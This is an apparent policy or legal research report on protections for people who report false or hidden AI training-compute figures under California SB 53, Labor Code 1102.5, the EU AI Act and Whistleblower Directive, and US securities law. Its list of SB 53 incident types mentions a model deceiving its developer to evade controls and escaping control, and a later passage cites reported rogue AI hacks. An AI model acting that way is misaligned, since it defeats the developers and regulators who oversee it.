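Section 1102.5, which FindLaw reproduces in full, bars employers from retaliating against an employee for giving information to a government or law enforcement agency, to someone with authority over the employee, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule. The belief can be wrong if the employee had good grounds for it. An engineer who calculates 1.05 x 10^26 FLOP from sound records should therefore keep this protection even if accounting for ten days of downtime later brings the total under the threshold.

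The section applies even when reporting is part of the employee's job, as it may be for compliance staff. It also protects people who refuse to take part in a violation and people whose employer only suspects them of reporting. *California High Court Defines Protected “Disclosure” Under Whistleblower Law* (National Law Review, 2023) describes a California Supreme Court ruling that a report can qualify even if it reveals nothing new. This helps in detecting misreported compute, because a convincing case may need a researcher to confirm what an engineer has already told the authority.

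The main weakness is that Section 1102.5 does not restrict an employer's actions against employees who violate the confidentiality of trade secret information. A developer could plausibly argue that its utilisation and token counts are trade secrets, and it is unclear how far a court would accept this. According to JD Supra's summary of *Erhart v. BofI*, the court held that a confidentiality agreement could not stop a bank employee from reporting suspected wrongdoing to federal regulators, but it considered separately whether he could take the bank's documents. An engineer is therefore probably safer telling the Attorney General what the utilisation was and where the records are than copying the dashboards.

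### What SB 53 adds

SB 53's own protection is for covered employees, meaning employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* lists four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (its parameters), and this results in death, injury or loss of property
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
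- the developer loses control of a model and someone dies or suffers injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute to the harm by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

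Covered employees can report a breach of SB 53. They can also report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no law. Section 1102.5 does not cover such reports. In both cases they need reasonable cause for their belief. In the text that Counsel Stack publishes, they can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. This part of the law has no exception for trade secrets, which may be its greatest practical advantage for someone reporting compute.

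SB 53's protection has a gap for reports about compute. Its whistleblower rules bind only frontier developers, which must have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 FLOP to train a model. If a covered employee is dismissed for reporting that the company crossed the threshold, and the run actually used 0.95 x 10^26 FLOP, SB 53 never applied to the company unless it had intended to go higher or had trained another model above the threshold. This is true however reasonable the employee's belief was. The employee would have to rely on section 1102.5, which binds employers of every kind.

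SB 53 also requires large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. Each month, the company must update the employee who made the report on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share reports and responses with its officers and directors. It may leave out an officer or director whom the report accuses, but it does not have to. This exception helps only if the employee knows whom to accuse. An engineer may find a false utilisation figure in the compliance file without knowing which executive asked for it, and that executive could then receive the report.

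An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but the Institute for Law & AI points out that protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause. Someone who honestly but carelessly counts all the chips in a cluster instead of only those used in the run could use the channel properly and still have no claim if the company identifies and punishes them. The Institute thinks companies will often be able to identify the person, and SB 53 does not expressly prohibit them from trying. Anonymity offers little protection if only five people know the total compute for a run.

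### When a false figure breaks SB 53

SB 53 does not require developers to declare training compute, so a false figure matters only when it causes or hides a breach of another duty. The table shows how the law applies to conduct involving compute, based on the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. Here, "framework" means the document in which a large frontier developer explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk.

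| Conduct | Does it break SB 53? | Can the state seek a penalty? |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model trained above 10^26 FLOP without a transparency report | Yes | Only from a large frontier developer |
| Passing 10^26 FLOP as a company with over $500 million in revenue and publishing no framework | Yes, even before release | Yes |
| Passing 10^26 FLOP as a smaller company and keeping the model unreleased | No, unless the company also fails to report a critical safety incident | No |
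| Using a false figure to support a claim about catastrophic risk | Yes, if the claim is materially false or misleading and was not both reasonable and in good faith | Only from a large frontier developer |
| Using a false figure to skip a test that the company's own framework requires | Yes, for a large frontier developer | Yes |
| Publishing a false figure for a model that already has its transparency report | Usually not | No |
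| Giving the European Commission a false figure | Not in itself | No |

The ban on false statements covers statements about catastrophic risk and its management. For large developers, it also covers statements about whether they follow their frameworks. A developer might announce that a new model needs no testing for dangerous abilities because it used less compute than an older model that passed. If the compute figure is false and the conclusion depends on it, the announcement could break the law. Publishing the same figure on its own in a technical paper probably could not, because the figure is not a claim about risk. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, an exemption that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed among the amendments to the bill. To overcome it, an insider would need evidence of what the developer knew, as with the EU's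 "best judgement" rule.

A concealed run at a large frontier developer is harder to classify. The company must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. If it never assesses the hidden model, it may have nothing to summarise. A more promising argument is that the company has failed to follow its framework, which must describe how it manages the risks of internal use. To make that argument, the insider would have to know what the company committed to in the framework as well as how much compute the run used.

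These rules also make an early warning less useful. An insider at a smaller developer may learn weeks before a run begins that it will pass 10^26 FLOP, but the transparency report is not due until the company releases the model. A report to the state before then may not describe a violation, so Section 1102.5 might not protect the person who made it. A covered employee would have to show a catastrophic risk, which a large amount of compute does not establish on its own.

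California collects no compute figures, so a false official figure is more likely to be in an EU filing. Section 1102.5 covers only violations of American law. An engineer in San Francisco who reports a false EU filing therefore has no clear protection under the section, unless the same conduct also breaks a state or federal law, for example by misleading investors.

### Four people with evidence about one model

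Suppose a Californian developer trains a model with 2.5 x 10^26 FLOP and releases it without a transparency report. Four people each learn something about the training run from their work and report it to the Attorney General.

| Person | Section 1102.5 | SB 53's own protection | How sure is the protection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure engineer at the developer | Applies | Applies only if the job includes managing the relevant risks | Strong, apart from trade secrets |
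| Finance analyst at the developer | Applies if the records give reasonable cause | Almost certainly does not apply | Depends on the evidence |
| Cluster operator at a cloud company | Probably applies if the operator works in California | Does not apply, unless the cloud company is itself a frontier developer and the operator is a covered employee | Moderate in California, weak elsewhere |
| Independent contractor | Applies only if a court treats the contractor as an employee | Has the same problem, and the contractor must also meet the definition of a covered employee | Weak |

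The engineer does not need to be a covered employee to report the missing document. Whether the engineer qualifies as a covered employee depends on how broadly a court reads the definition. Critical safety incidents include some thefts of model weights, so the Institute for Law & AI thinks a broad reading could include anyone responsible for information security. An engineer who controls access to the machines that store the weights might qualify, while one who only makes training faster probably would not. A narrow reading would include only the safety team, or part of it.

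The finance analyst has the same status under section 1102.5 but may have weaker grounds for belief, since chip-hours billed to a whole project include experiments. Those grounds are stronger if the invoices tie the hours to one run or a colleague confirms that the hours were for training. Raising the question with a manager who has authority to investigate is also a protected disclosure if the analyst already has reasonable cause to suspect a violation.

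The difficulty for the cluster operator is that the customer, not the operator's employer, broke the law. California Corporate & Securities Law's *Court Extends California Whistleblower Protection To Third Party Violations* (2013) explains that section 1102.5 does not specify whose violation counts. In *McVeigh v. Recology San Francisco*, the Court of Appeal held that the section protects reports about third parties, and Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), a guide for employers, still cites the ruling. The court gave contractors and fellow employees as examples. It did not mention customers, but its reasoning does not seem to exclude them.

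The operator's location could matter more. In *Daramola v. Oracle*, a federal appeals court ruled that section 1102.5 did not protect a Canadian who worked in Canada for a subsidiary of an American company (Oncidi, 2024). In July 2026 a California court refused to apply two other employment laws to a remote worker in Utah, even though his employer had its headquarters in California. The court started from a presumption that California's laws do not apply outside the state, and looked at where the employee, his supervisor and the relevant events were (CDF Labor Law, *The Long Arm of the California Labor Code*, 2026). The same presumption would apply to an operator at a data centre in Texas, and to a developer's own engineers if they worked there.

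Independent contractors have the least certain position. Advocate's *The profound potency of Labor Code section 1102.5(b)* concludes that section 1102.5 does not protect them. It relies on the 2019 ruling in *Bennett v. Rancho California Water District*, which, according to Justia, required the claimant to prove employment under the traditional common law definition. Later that year, however, the legislature adopted a test that is easier for workers to meet, and the California Labor and Workforce Development Agency says that this test determines who is an employee under the Labor Code. Under the test, as set out in LegalFina's *Section § 2775*, a worker is presumed to be an employee unless the hiring company proves that it does not control the work, that the work is outside its usual business, and that the worker runs an independent trade of the same kind. An AI developer would struggle to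 prove that training models was outside its usual business. Some occupations are exempt from the test, and it is uncertain whether a court would apply it instead of *Bennett* to a whistleblower's claim.

Many people whom AI companies call contractors are in a better position because they are employees of another firm, and section 1102.5 defines "employer" to include some companies that use workers supplied by others. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) advises AI developers to check their suppliers' contracts for similar reasons.

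### Criticism of the protections

The Institute for Law & AI reads the two laws together as protecting all employees who report violations of SB 53. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objected that the definition of a covered employee excludes contractors, consultants, outside auditors and most of a company's own staff, and that the threshold for catastrophic risk is too high and too hard to prove. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

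SB 53's text supports the Institute's view on reports of a breach. It expressly preserves the right of employees it does not cover to report violations of the act under section 1102.5. Luskin finds this clause unclear and takes it as an admission that many AI employees lack SB 53's own rights. Many do lack them, but an engineer who reports a missing transparency report does not need most of them. However, the engineer is not guaranteed access to the anonymous channel and, more seriously, is subject to the trade secret exception.

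The threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion also matters less for compute than for other safety concerns, because someone who reports a breach does not have to prove any danger. The threshold does matter when the developer has broken no rule, as when a smaller company trains a very large model and keeps it internal. "Illusion" is then a fair description for most employees, and it is fair for many contractors in any situation.

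### Penalties and private remedies

An employer that retaliates in breach of section 1102.5 faces a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, paid to the employee. A large frontier developer that breaks SB 53's publication, reporting or truthfulness rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The legislature lowered this maximum from $10 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the $1 million maximum is 0.2% of that revenue and the $10,000 maximum is 0.002%.

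The Institute for Law & AI calls the smaller penalty meagre but accepts that private lawsuits could deter retaliation. According to CSU Dominguez Hills' *Whistleblower Protection Act*, a notice for staff, an employer that retaliates may have to reinstate the whistleblower and pay lost wages. LegalFina's *Section § 1101*, which covers the surrounding parts of the Labor Code, confirms that an employee can also recover damages. A well-paid engineer's lost earnings could easily be many times the $10,000 penalty. Luskin complains that SB 53 does not specify back pay or damages, but the law lets employees combine its remedies with those of other laws.

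If an employee shows that their report probably contributed to their dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court with reasonable cause to believe that retaliation occurred can also issue a temporary order, for instance to halt a dismissal, and the order stays in force during an appeal. The employee still takes a financial risk by suing. Littler's *Courts Clarify California Whistleblower Law* reports that in *Lampkin v. County of Los Angeles* (2025), a court held that an employer does not have to pay the employee's legal fees if it proves it would have acted the same way anyway.

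SB 53 may do more to protect whistleblowers at smaller frontier developers than to correct the problems they report. The state cannot fine these developers under the law for a missing transparency report, and according to the National Law Review, private individuals cannot sue over one. But if a developer dismisses an engineer who reported the omission, the engineer can sue over the dismissal.

### Implementation up to December 2026

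*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes SB 53 as a law that relies on developers to manage and disclose risks while giving government the power to check their claims. It considers several choices important for implementation, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how the state should sort incoming information. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The second description is more accurate for compute, because the state receives no figure to verify.

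Gray and Noveroske, two lawyers who wrote a guide to the law, noted early on that the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) had not yet released its official reporting system. Cal OES now has a portal, on its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, for reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of risk from internal use. An allegation that a company has secretly passed 10^26 FLOP fits neither category, so the Attorney General is the more obvious recipient. The Attorney General's whistleblower hotline must keep a caller's identity confidential during its initial review, although the duty does not clearly last beyond that. The Institute for Law & AI is therefore too pessimistic when it finds no confidentiality requirement in the external channels.

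Attorney General Rob Bonta has shown that he will pursue a leading developer. In late September he subpoenaed OpenAI while investigating a hacking incident involving its models and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November he sued, alleging that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Neither step is much evidence of how his office would treat a tip about compute, since the incident was already public. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's incident, which the law's author, Senator Scott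 Wiener, called a mistake.

In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California agencies to develop recommendations on mandatory independent verification and on auditors working inside AI companies. The recommendations were due on 16 November but had not been published when Moses (2026) wrote *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. Two other new laws deal with AI auditors, but neither requires a developer to undergo an audit. If the state introduces private auditors, it may need to amend the whistleblower rules. An outside auditor is normally neither a government agency nor someone with authority over the employee, so an engineer who tells one about a false compute figure may have no protection.

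Nobody is publicly known to have used SB 53's channels to report training compute. The Attorney General must publish anonymised information about covered employees' reports every year from 1 January 2027, but the law does not require the same for reports that other employees make under section 1102.5. The figures may therefore omit reports from most infrastructure engineers, finance analysts and cluster operators, and a count of zero would be poor evidence that nobody had reported a compute violation.

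## Reporting under European Union law

The EU protects people who report breaches of the AI Act through an older, general whistleblowing law. *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), known as the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum standards of protection in listed areas of EU law, such as product safety, financial services and data protection. The list does not name the AI Act. Under Article 87 of the Act, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, the Directive applies to reports of infringements of the Act and to the protection of the people who make them.

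Article 87 of the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. Pingen (2026) explains in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* that until then, the Whistleblower Directive did not automatically protect people who reported violations of the Act, and confidentiality was their main safeguard. Insiders could qualify for protection only if the same facts fell under an area the Directive already listed. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a group that supports insiders at AI companies, argued in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) that the Directive already covered the AI Act because the Act is itself a product safety law. An engineer who reported a missing compute notification before August 2026 would probably have had to rely on that argument.

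### Later amendments and national law

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems but left Article 87 unchanged. Under an older transition rule, which matters more for compute, providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini. If an employee reports in December 2026 that a notification for one of these models is missing, the omission may not yet be a breach.

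National law creates more doubt. A directive tells member states what their laws must achieve, and an employee who sues a private employer normally relies on the national law. In their guide to the Directive for people in AI, Koivula and Koch found that every member state had adopted such a law by July 2025. However, in 2024 the European Commission had reported shortcomings in several of these laws, including in the breaches they covered and their protection against retaliation. Member states had also not yet added the AI Act to their laws. If a national law lists the EU rules it covers and omits the Act, an employer could argue that the employee's report was unprotected. The employee could reply that Article 87 is part of a regulation, which applies directly without national legislation. It is uncertain which argument a court would accept.

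### Who qualifies

The Directive protects anyone who learned of a breach through work. This includes employees, former staff, job applicants, self-employed people, shareholders, directors, trainees, and people who work under the supervision of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. The breach can be in another organisation that the person deals with through work, so a cluster operator at a cloud company can report a customer. The Directive also protects people who help someone make a report and colleagues who could suffer retaliation. The ban on retaliation covers cancelling a contract for services, refusing to renew a temporary contract and blacklisting someone across an industry, which are the harms a contractor has most reason to fear.

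A whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true at the time and that it fell within the Directive's scope. Reasonable suspicion is enough, so an engineer who has sound records but makes an honest mistake is still protected, as in California. Member states must penalise people who knowingly report false information.

The scope requirement is harder to meet for a concealed run. Article 2(8) of the AI Act, in the text published by the Emerging Technology Observatory, excludes research, testing and development from the Act before a model goes on the market. Koivula and Koch think it will remain unclear whether the Directive protects reports about risks arising only from a company's internal use of a model. Some internal use counts as placing a model on the market, so an engineer has better grounds for a report with evidence that the company plans to sell the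 model in the EU or already needs it for a service there.

The definition of a breach is otherwise broad and includes potential breaches that are very likely to occur. For example, if an engineer learns during planning that a model for the EU market will take 2 x 10^25 FLOP and that an executive has decided not to notify the Commission, the engineer can report this before training starts, whereas a similar warning in California might not describe a violation. The definition also includes acts that defeat the purpose of a rule without clearly breaking its wording, which could help a researcher who sees a developer relabel its synthetic data work to exploit an ambiguity in the guidelines.

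### Internal, external and public reports

An insider can report first to either the company or an authority. Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal channel, with an impartial person or department to follow up reports, and must give the insider feedback within about three months. Member states must encourage internal reporting where the company can deal with the breach effectively and the insider sees no risk of retaliation. Internal reporting suits an honest mistake, such as an engineer using the wrong peak speed for a chip, but is a poor choice if a senior executive asked for the false figure.

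External reports normally go to a national authority, but the Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). A national authority would therefore have to forward a report about training compute to it. The Directive gives people who report straight to an EU body the same protection as those who report to a national authority. Koivula and Koch nevertheless expected national authorities to offer the strongest protection, though they wrote before the AI Office had its own channel. The Directive's confidentiality rules are addressed to member states, but according to AIWI, the AI Office has since voluntarily adopted the same standards.

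Insiders who go public have protection in fewer circumstances. They qualify if they have made an external report and the authority took no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. They can also go public at once if they reasonably believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public, that an external report would risk retaliation, or that the authority is unlikely to deal with the breach effectively, for instance because someone may destroy the evidence. An engineer who sees a manager deleting job logs therefore has a better case for going public at once than one who knows only of a missing notification, which is not in itself an imminent danger. The Directive also leaves in place any national laws that protect people who speak to the press.

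### Burden of proof, confidentiality clauses and trade secrets

Under the Directive, a whistleblower who goes to court has to show only that they reported and then suffered harm. The court must then presume that the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves it had justified grounds. This is easier for the employee than California's rule, which first requires them to show a probable link between the report and the dismissal. But California sets a demanding standard for the employer's proof, while the Directive does not specify one.

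Employers cannot remove these rights by contract. A whistleblower does not violate a confidentiality agreement by reporting if they had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach of EU law. The same condition applies to trade secrets, so an engineer could give the AI Office the utilisation, chip-hours and dates of a run even if the company treats them as secret. The engineer would have more trouble justifying the disclosure of the model's design, which is mostly irrelevant to a compute figure. The same engineer would have less protection in California, where section 1102.5 of the Labor Code has an exception for trade secrets.

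The Directive also removes liability for obtaining the records, unless doing so was a crime in its own right. An engineer who copies a dashboard they use every day is therefore much safer than one who breaks into the compliance department's files. The Directive does not override legal professional privilege, which keeps communications between lawyers and clients confidential. A lawyer who saw the compute figure fall between drafts may therefore be unable to report it, while a compliance officer without that duty of confidentiality could.

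### The AI Office's whistleblower tool

The AI Office opened its whistleblower tool on 24 November 2025 (Agence Europe, *European Commission encourages whistleblowers to report potential abuses of AI systems*, 2025). People with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models can submit a report and documents in any official EU language, without giving a name. They then get a secure inbox where they can follow progress and answer questions anonymously. The AI Office can use these questions to get important details that a first report about compute will often leave out, such as whether the chip-hours include experiments.

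According to Pingen, the AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days and tells the whistleblower within 14 whether it is competent to handle the case. It gives feedback on its actions within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances. AIWI, which advised on the tool's policies, says that three designated staff members receive all the reports and need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties, but acknowledges that it cannot verify these protections in practice.

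The AI Office has two other channels, but neither suits an insider with evidence about compute. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, one is for complaints about AI systems, the other is for companies that build products on someone else's model, and both require the filer's name.

The European Commission's page on the tool does not give the number of reports received. The Directive requires member states to send the Commission annual statistics, but these cover reports to national authorities, so they would omit reports made directly to the AI Office.

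### From a report to a fine

Suppose a French developer trains a model for 15 million H100-hours at 41% utilisation, using about 2.2 x 10^25 FLOP. It sells the model in the EU but never notifies the Commission. An infrastructure engineer in Paris sees that the model is missing from the Commission's public list and submits the job schedule and utilisation records through the AI Office's whistleblower tool. Even at 20% utilisation, the total would be 1.1 x 10^25 FLOP, still above the 10^25 notification threshold, so the AI Office has good reason to take the report seriously.

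The engineer should hear within 14 working days that the AI Office is competent to handle the report. The Office may then approach the company informally. Wilson Sonsini reports that the Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers if these fail. This approach works well for honest errors, but it would give a dishonest developer time to prepare an explanation.

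The Commission's main formal power is in Article 91 of the AI Act. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*, the Commission can demand the technical documentation that providers must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. An engineer's report makes this power much more useful because the AI Office can request the logs of a particular training job instead of accepting a total compute figure. To avoid revealing that it has a source, the AI Office could first request the standard documentation, which it can demand from any provider.

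The company must then produce records that confirm the report or risk a separate fine for a false answer. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission can act against negligence as well as intent. So even if the company claims that it forgot to estimate the compute, the engineer's evidence can support a fine without proof that an executive lied.

The Commission's other powers are less suited to checking compute. It can demand access to a model, including its weights, to evaluate it. The weights would reveal the number of parameters but not the number of training tokens, and the short formula needs both. The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office power to enter premises and examine records when it supervises AI systems, but not when it enforces the duties of model providers. The Commission therefore depends heavily on what the company hands over, and an insider who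 knows which records exist can tell it what is missing.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) sets out the procedure for fines. The Commission sends its preliminary findings to the company and allows at least 21 days for a reply. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before opening proceedings. To do this, it needs initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. Exceeding 10^25 FLOP without notifying the Commission might not be enough to justify interim measures.

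The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €2 billion in turnover could be fined up to €60 million, and one with €100 million up to €15 million, which is 15% of its turnover. This is a much greater threat to small developers than SB 53, under which California cannot fine them for a missing transparency report. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and if the conduct continues, that period starts only when the conduct ends, so a former employee could still make a useful report years after the training run.

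The same regulation creates a risk for the engineer. After the preliminary findings, the company can ask to see the Commission's file. The company gets redacted copies of the documents that the findings mention, but a small group of its outside lawyers and experts can normally see every document without redactions, provided they don't pass the contents on. Under the regulation, anyone who voluntarily supplies documents agrees to this access. There is no separate rule for whistleblowers, but the Commission can withhold a document in exceptional circumstances if disclosure would do too much harm. It is unclear how these rules fit with the AI Office's promise to ask for consent before it shares identifying information. A screenshot from an account that only four people use could identify the engineer even without a name. The AI Office could reduce the risk by using the engineer's records only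 to decide what to request from the company, and basing its findings on the company's own copies.

### Staff outside the EU

The AI Act applies to any provider that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Whistleblower Directive has a narrower reach. According to Koivula and Koch, it applies only if EU law governs the working relationship. They think this includes someone who works abroad under an EU contract and someone who works in the EU under a foreign one. AIWI mentions only contracts governed by EU law, so protection under a foreign contract is less certain. On either reading, the directive does not protect an engineer who works in San Francisco under a Californian contract.

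Most people who train frontier models work outside the EU, mainly in the United States. They can use the AI Office's tool, but EU law cannot stop an American employer from firing them or suing them for breaking a confidentiality agreement. Since section 1102.5 does not clearly cover a false EU filing either, their main safeguard is anonymity, which is weak if few people know the total compute.

AIWI argues that insiders outside the EU may still have good reasons to use the AI Office's reporting tool, including its confidentiality and the office's expertise. It compares the tool with the whistleblower programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which made about 20% of its awards in 2021 to people outside the United States. The comparison shows that people will report to a foreign regulator, but unlike the AI Office, the SEC pays for information, which can compensate people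 for the risk of losing their jobs. American insiders may also qualify for SEC protection if their company misled its shareholders, though this requires a separate procedure.

An American developer's European staff are better protected than their American colleagues but may know less about how much compute a training run used. They may include the people who prepare the developer's EU filings, who see the reported figure but not the cluster's logs. A compliance officer in Dublin could safely report that a figure was false, but would first need to learn the true figure from colleagues in California.

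### Comparison with California

The table compares the same four kinds of worker when each reports a breach of local law where they work. It assumes that the member state has implemented the Directive properly and that each worker has reasonable grounds for the report.

| Person | California: missing SB 53 transparency report | EU: missing AI Act notification |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure engineer at the developer | Strong, apart from trade secrets | Strong, including for necessary trade secrets |
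| Finance analyst at the developer | Good if the records support the belief, with the same trade secret problem | Strong |
| Cluster operator at a cloud company | Moderate | Strong, because the Directive covers breaches at organisations the person deals with through work |
| Independent contractor | Weak | Strong, including against cancellation of the contract |

The difference is greatest for contractors, whom SB 53's own protections leave out, and for the staff of cloud companies.

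California law is better suited than EU law to reporting some concealed training runs, because a large frontier developer without a published framework violates SB 53 even if it never releases the model. An employee in Paris who reports the same kind of run needs reasonable grounds to think that the AI Act applies to it. Those grounds may be hard to establish if the company describes the model as research and has told its staff nothing about a release.

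## Other legal routes in the United States

An engineer in San Francisco who finds a false compute figure in an EU filing has no clear protection under California's general whistleblower law or the EU's. If the developer sells shares to the public, federal securities law may protect the engineer. Workers in some other states have different rights, and Congress is considering bills that would add more. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the United States has no single federal whistleblower law, and that the protections for private-sector workers generally cover specific kinds of wrongdoing. Misreporting training compute is not one of them, so an insider has to show that the false figure was part of something another law forbids.

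The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Route | Status | Does it cover a false compute figure? | Who is protected | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | In force since 2002 | Only if it bears on what investors were told | Employees of listed companies and of some of their contractors | None |
| Dodd-Frank Act | In force since 2010 | Same | People who report to the SEC | 10–30% of the money collected, if penalties exceed $1 million |
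| New York Labor Law, section 740 | In force | Only if it breaks US law, hides a breach or creates a serious public danger | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Only if it hides another breach, or if the state starts asking for the figure | Has no whistleblower clause of its own | None |
| Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Same | Covered employees; others under an older state law | None |
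| Federal trade secret immunity | In force since 2016 | Yes, if an official receives it in confidence as part of a report of suspected lawbreaking | Anyone, but only against trade secret claims | None |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act and defence bill amendment | Proposed in May 2025 and June 2026 | Only if it breaks federal law or hides a serious danger | Employees; the amendment adds contractors | None |
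| Great American AI Act | Draft | Unclear | AI workers, on terms not yet settled | None known |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills | Proposed | Possibly, if a new regulator collects compute figures | Unclear | Unclear |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Passed by the Senate on 20 May 2026 | No, but it covers illegal exports of the chips | Anyone who reports an export breach | 10–30% of fines collected |

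### Securities law

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. The act bars listed companies from retaliating against employees who report what they reasonably believe to be securities fraud, certain other frauds or a breach of SEC rules. Employees can report to a federal agency, a member of Congress, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to investigate. The list does not include state officials or foreign regulators, so an engineer who sends evidence only to California's Attorney General or the EU's AI Office cannot count on this protection.

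An employee who wins can be reinstated with back pay. They must show that the report contributed to the dismissal, but since the Supreme Court decided *Murray v. UBS* (2024), they do not have to prove that the employer intended to retaliate. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the court extended the protection to employees of a listed company's private contractors. That might help a data centre worker, although the case concerned firms that manage investment funds.

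The Dodd-Frank Act added awards for people who give the SEC original information, including non-employees such as self-employed contractors. Compliance staff, who are the most likely to know what figure the company reported, generally qualify only in special circumstances or if they wait 120 days after reporting internally. The act also entitles a dismissed whistleblower to double back pay, but the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018) that this protection covers only people who have reported to the SEC. An engineer who is fired after telling only a manager has to rely on Sarbanes-Oxley.

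Google's parent company, Meta and Microsoft have been listed for years, and Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). Anthropic's staff could seek SEC awards before the listing, because private companies can also defraud their investors, but Sarbanes-Oxley mainly protects employees of listed companies. Listed companies must also make many more written statements to investors, and a false compute figure may make some of them untrue.

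Securities laws protect investors, so they do not automatically cover a lie to an AI regulator. A false statement usually counts as securities fraud only if it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Suppose a listed developer trains a model with 2.2 x 10^25 FLOP and reports 0.9 x 10^25 to the European Commission. If the developer has told investors nothing about the model's compute or its compliance with the AI Act, an engineer who reports the lie has a weak claim to protection under securities law.

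The claim is stronger if the annual report states that the company has notified the Commission of every model above the threshold. With $20 billion in turnover, the company could be fined up to $600 million, and investors might well want to know that. They would have less reason to care about a hidden breach of SB 53, which carries a maximum penalty of $1 million.

The engineer's securities claim is strongest if the company also gives investors the low figure, as proof that it trains models more cheaply than its rivals. Investors react to such claims. In January 2025 Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day after the Chinese company DeepSeek reported how cheaply it had trained a model. But a developer might instead give investors the true figure, to impress them, and give the regulator a lower one. The engineer would then have excellent evidence for the Commission but hardly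 any securities claim.

A finance analyst may have a better claim than an engineer when the company hides a whole run. Listed companies must keep accounts that reflect their transactions accurately and in reasonable detail. If a manager records $80 million of cloud bills for a secret training run as the cost of serving customers, the analyst can report the false entry without knowing how many operations the chips performed. Job logs and utilisation dashboards are not normally accounting records, so this argument is less useful to engineers.

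Even a successful SEC case might not correct the compute figure. The SEC would punish the company for misleading its investors, and it has no duty to work out which AI rules apply to the model.

### New York and Illinois

In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey groups California, New York and Illinois as states whose laws on advanced AI rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. He considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. New York and Illinois have followed California in using a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which developers their laws cover, but none of the three states expressly requires those developers to disclose their training compute.

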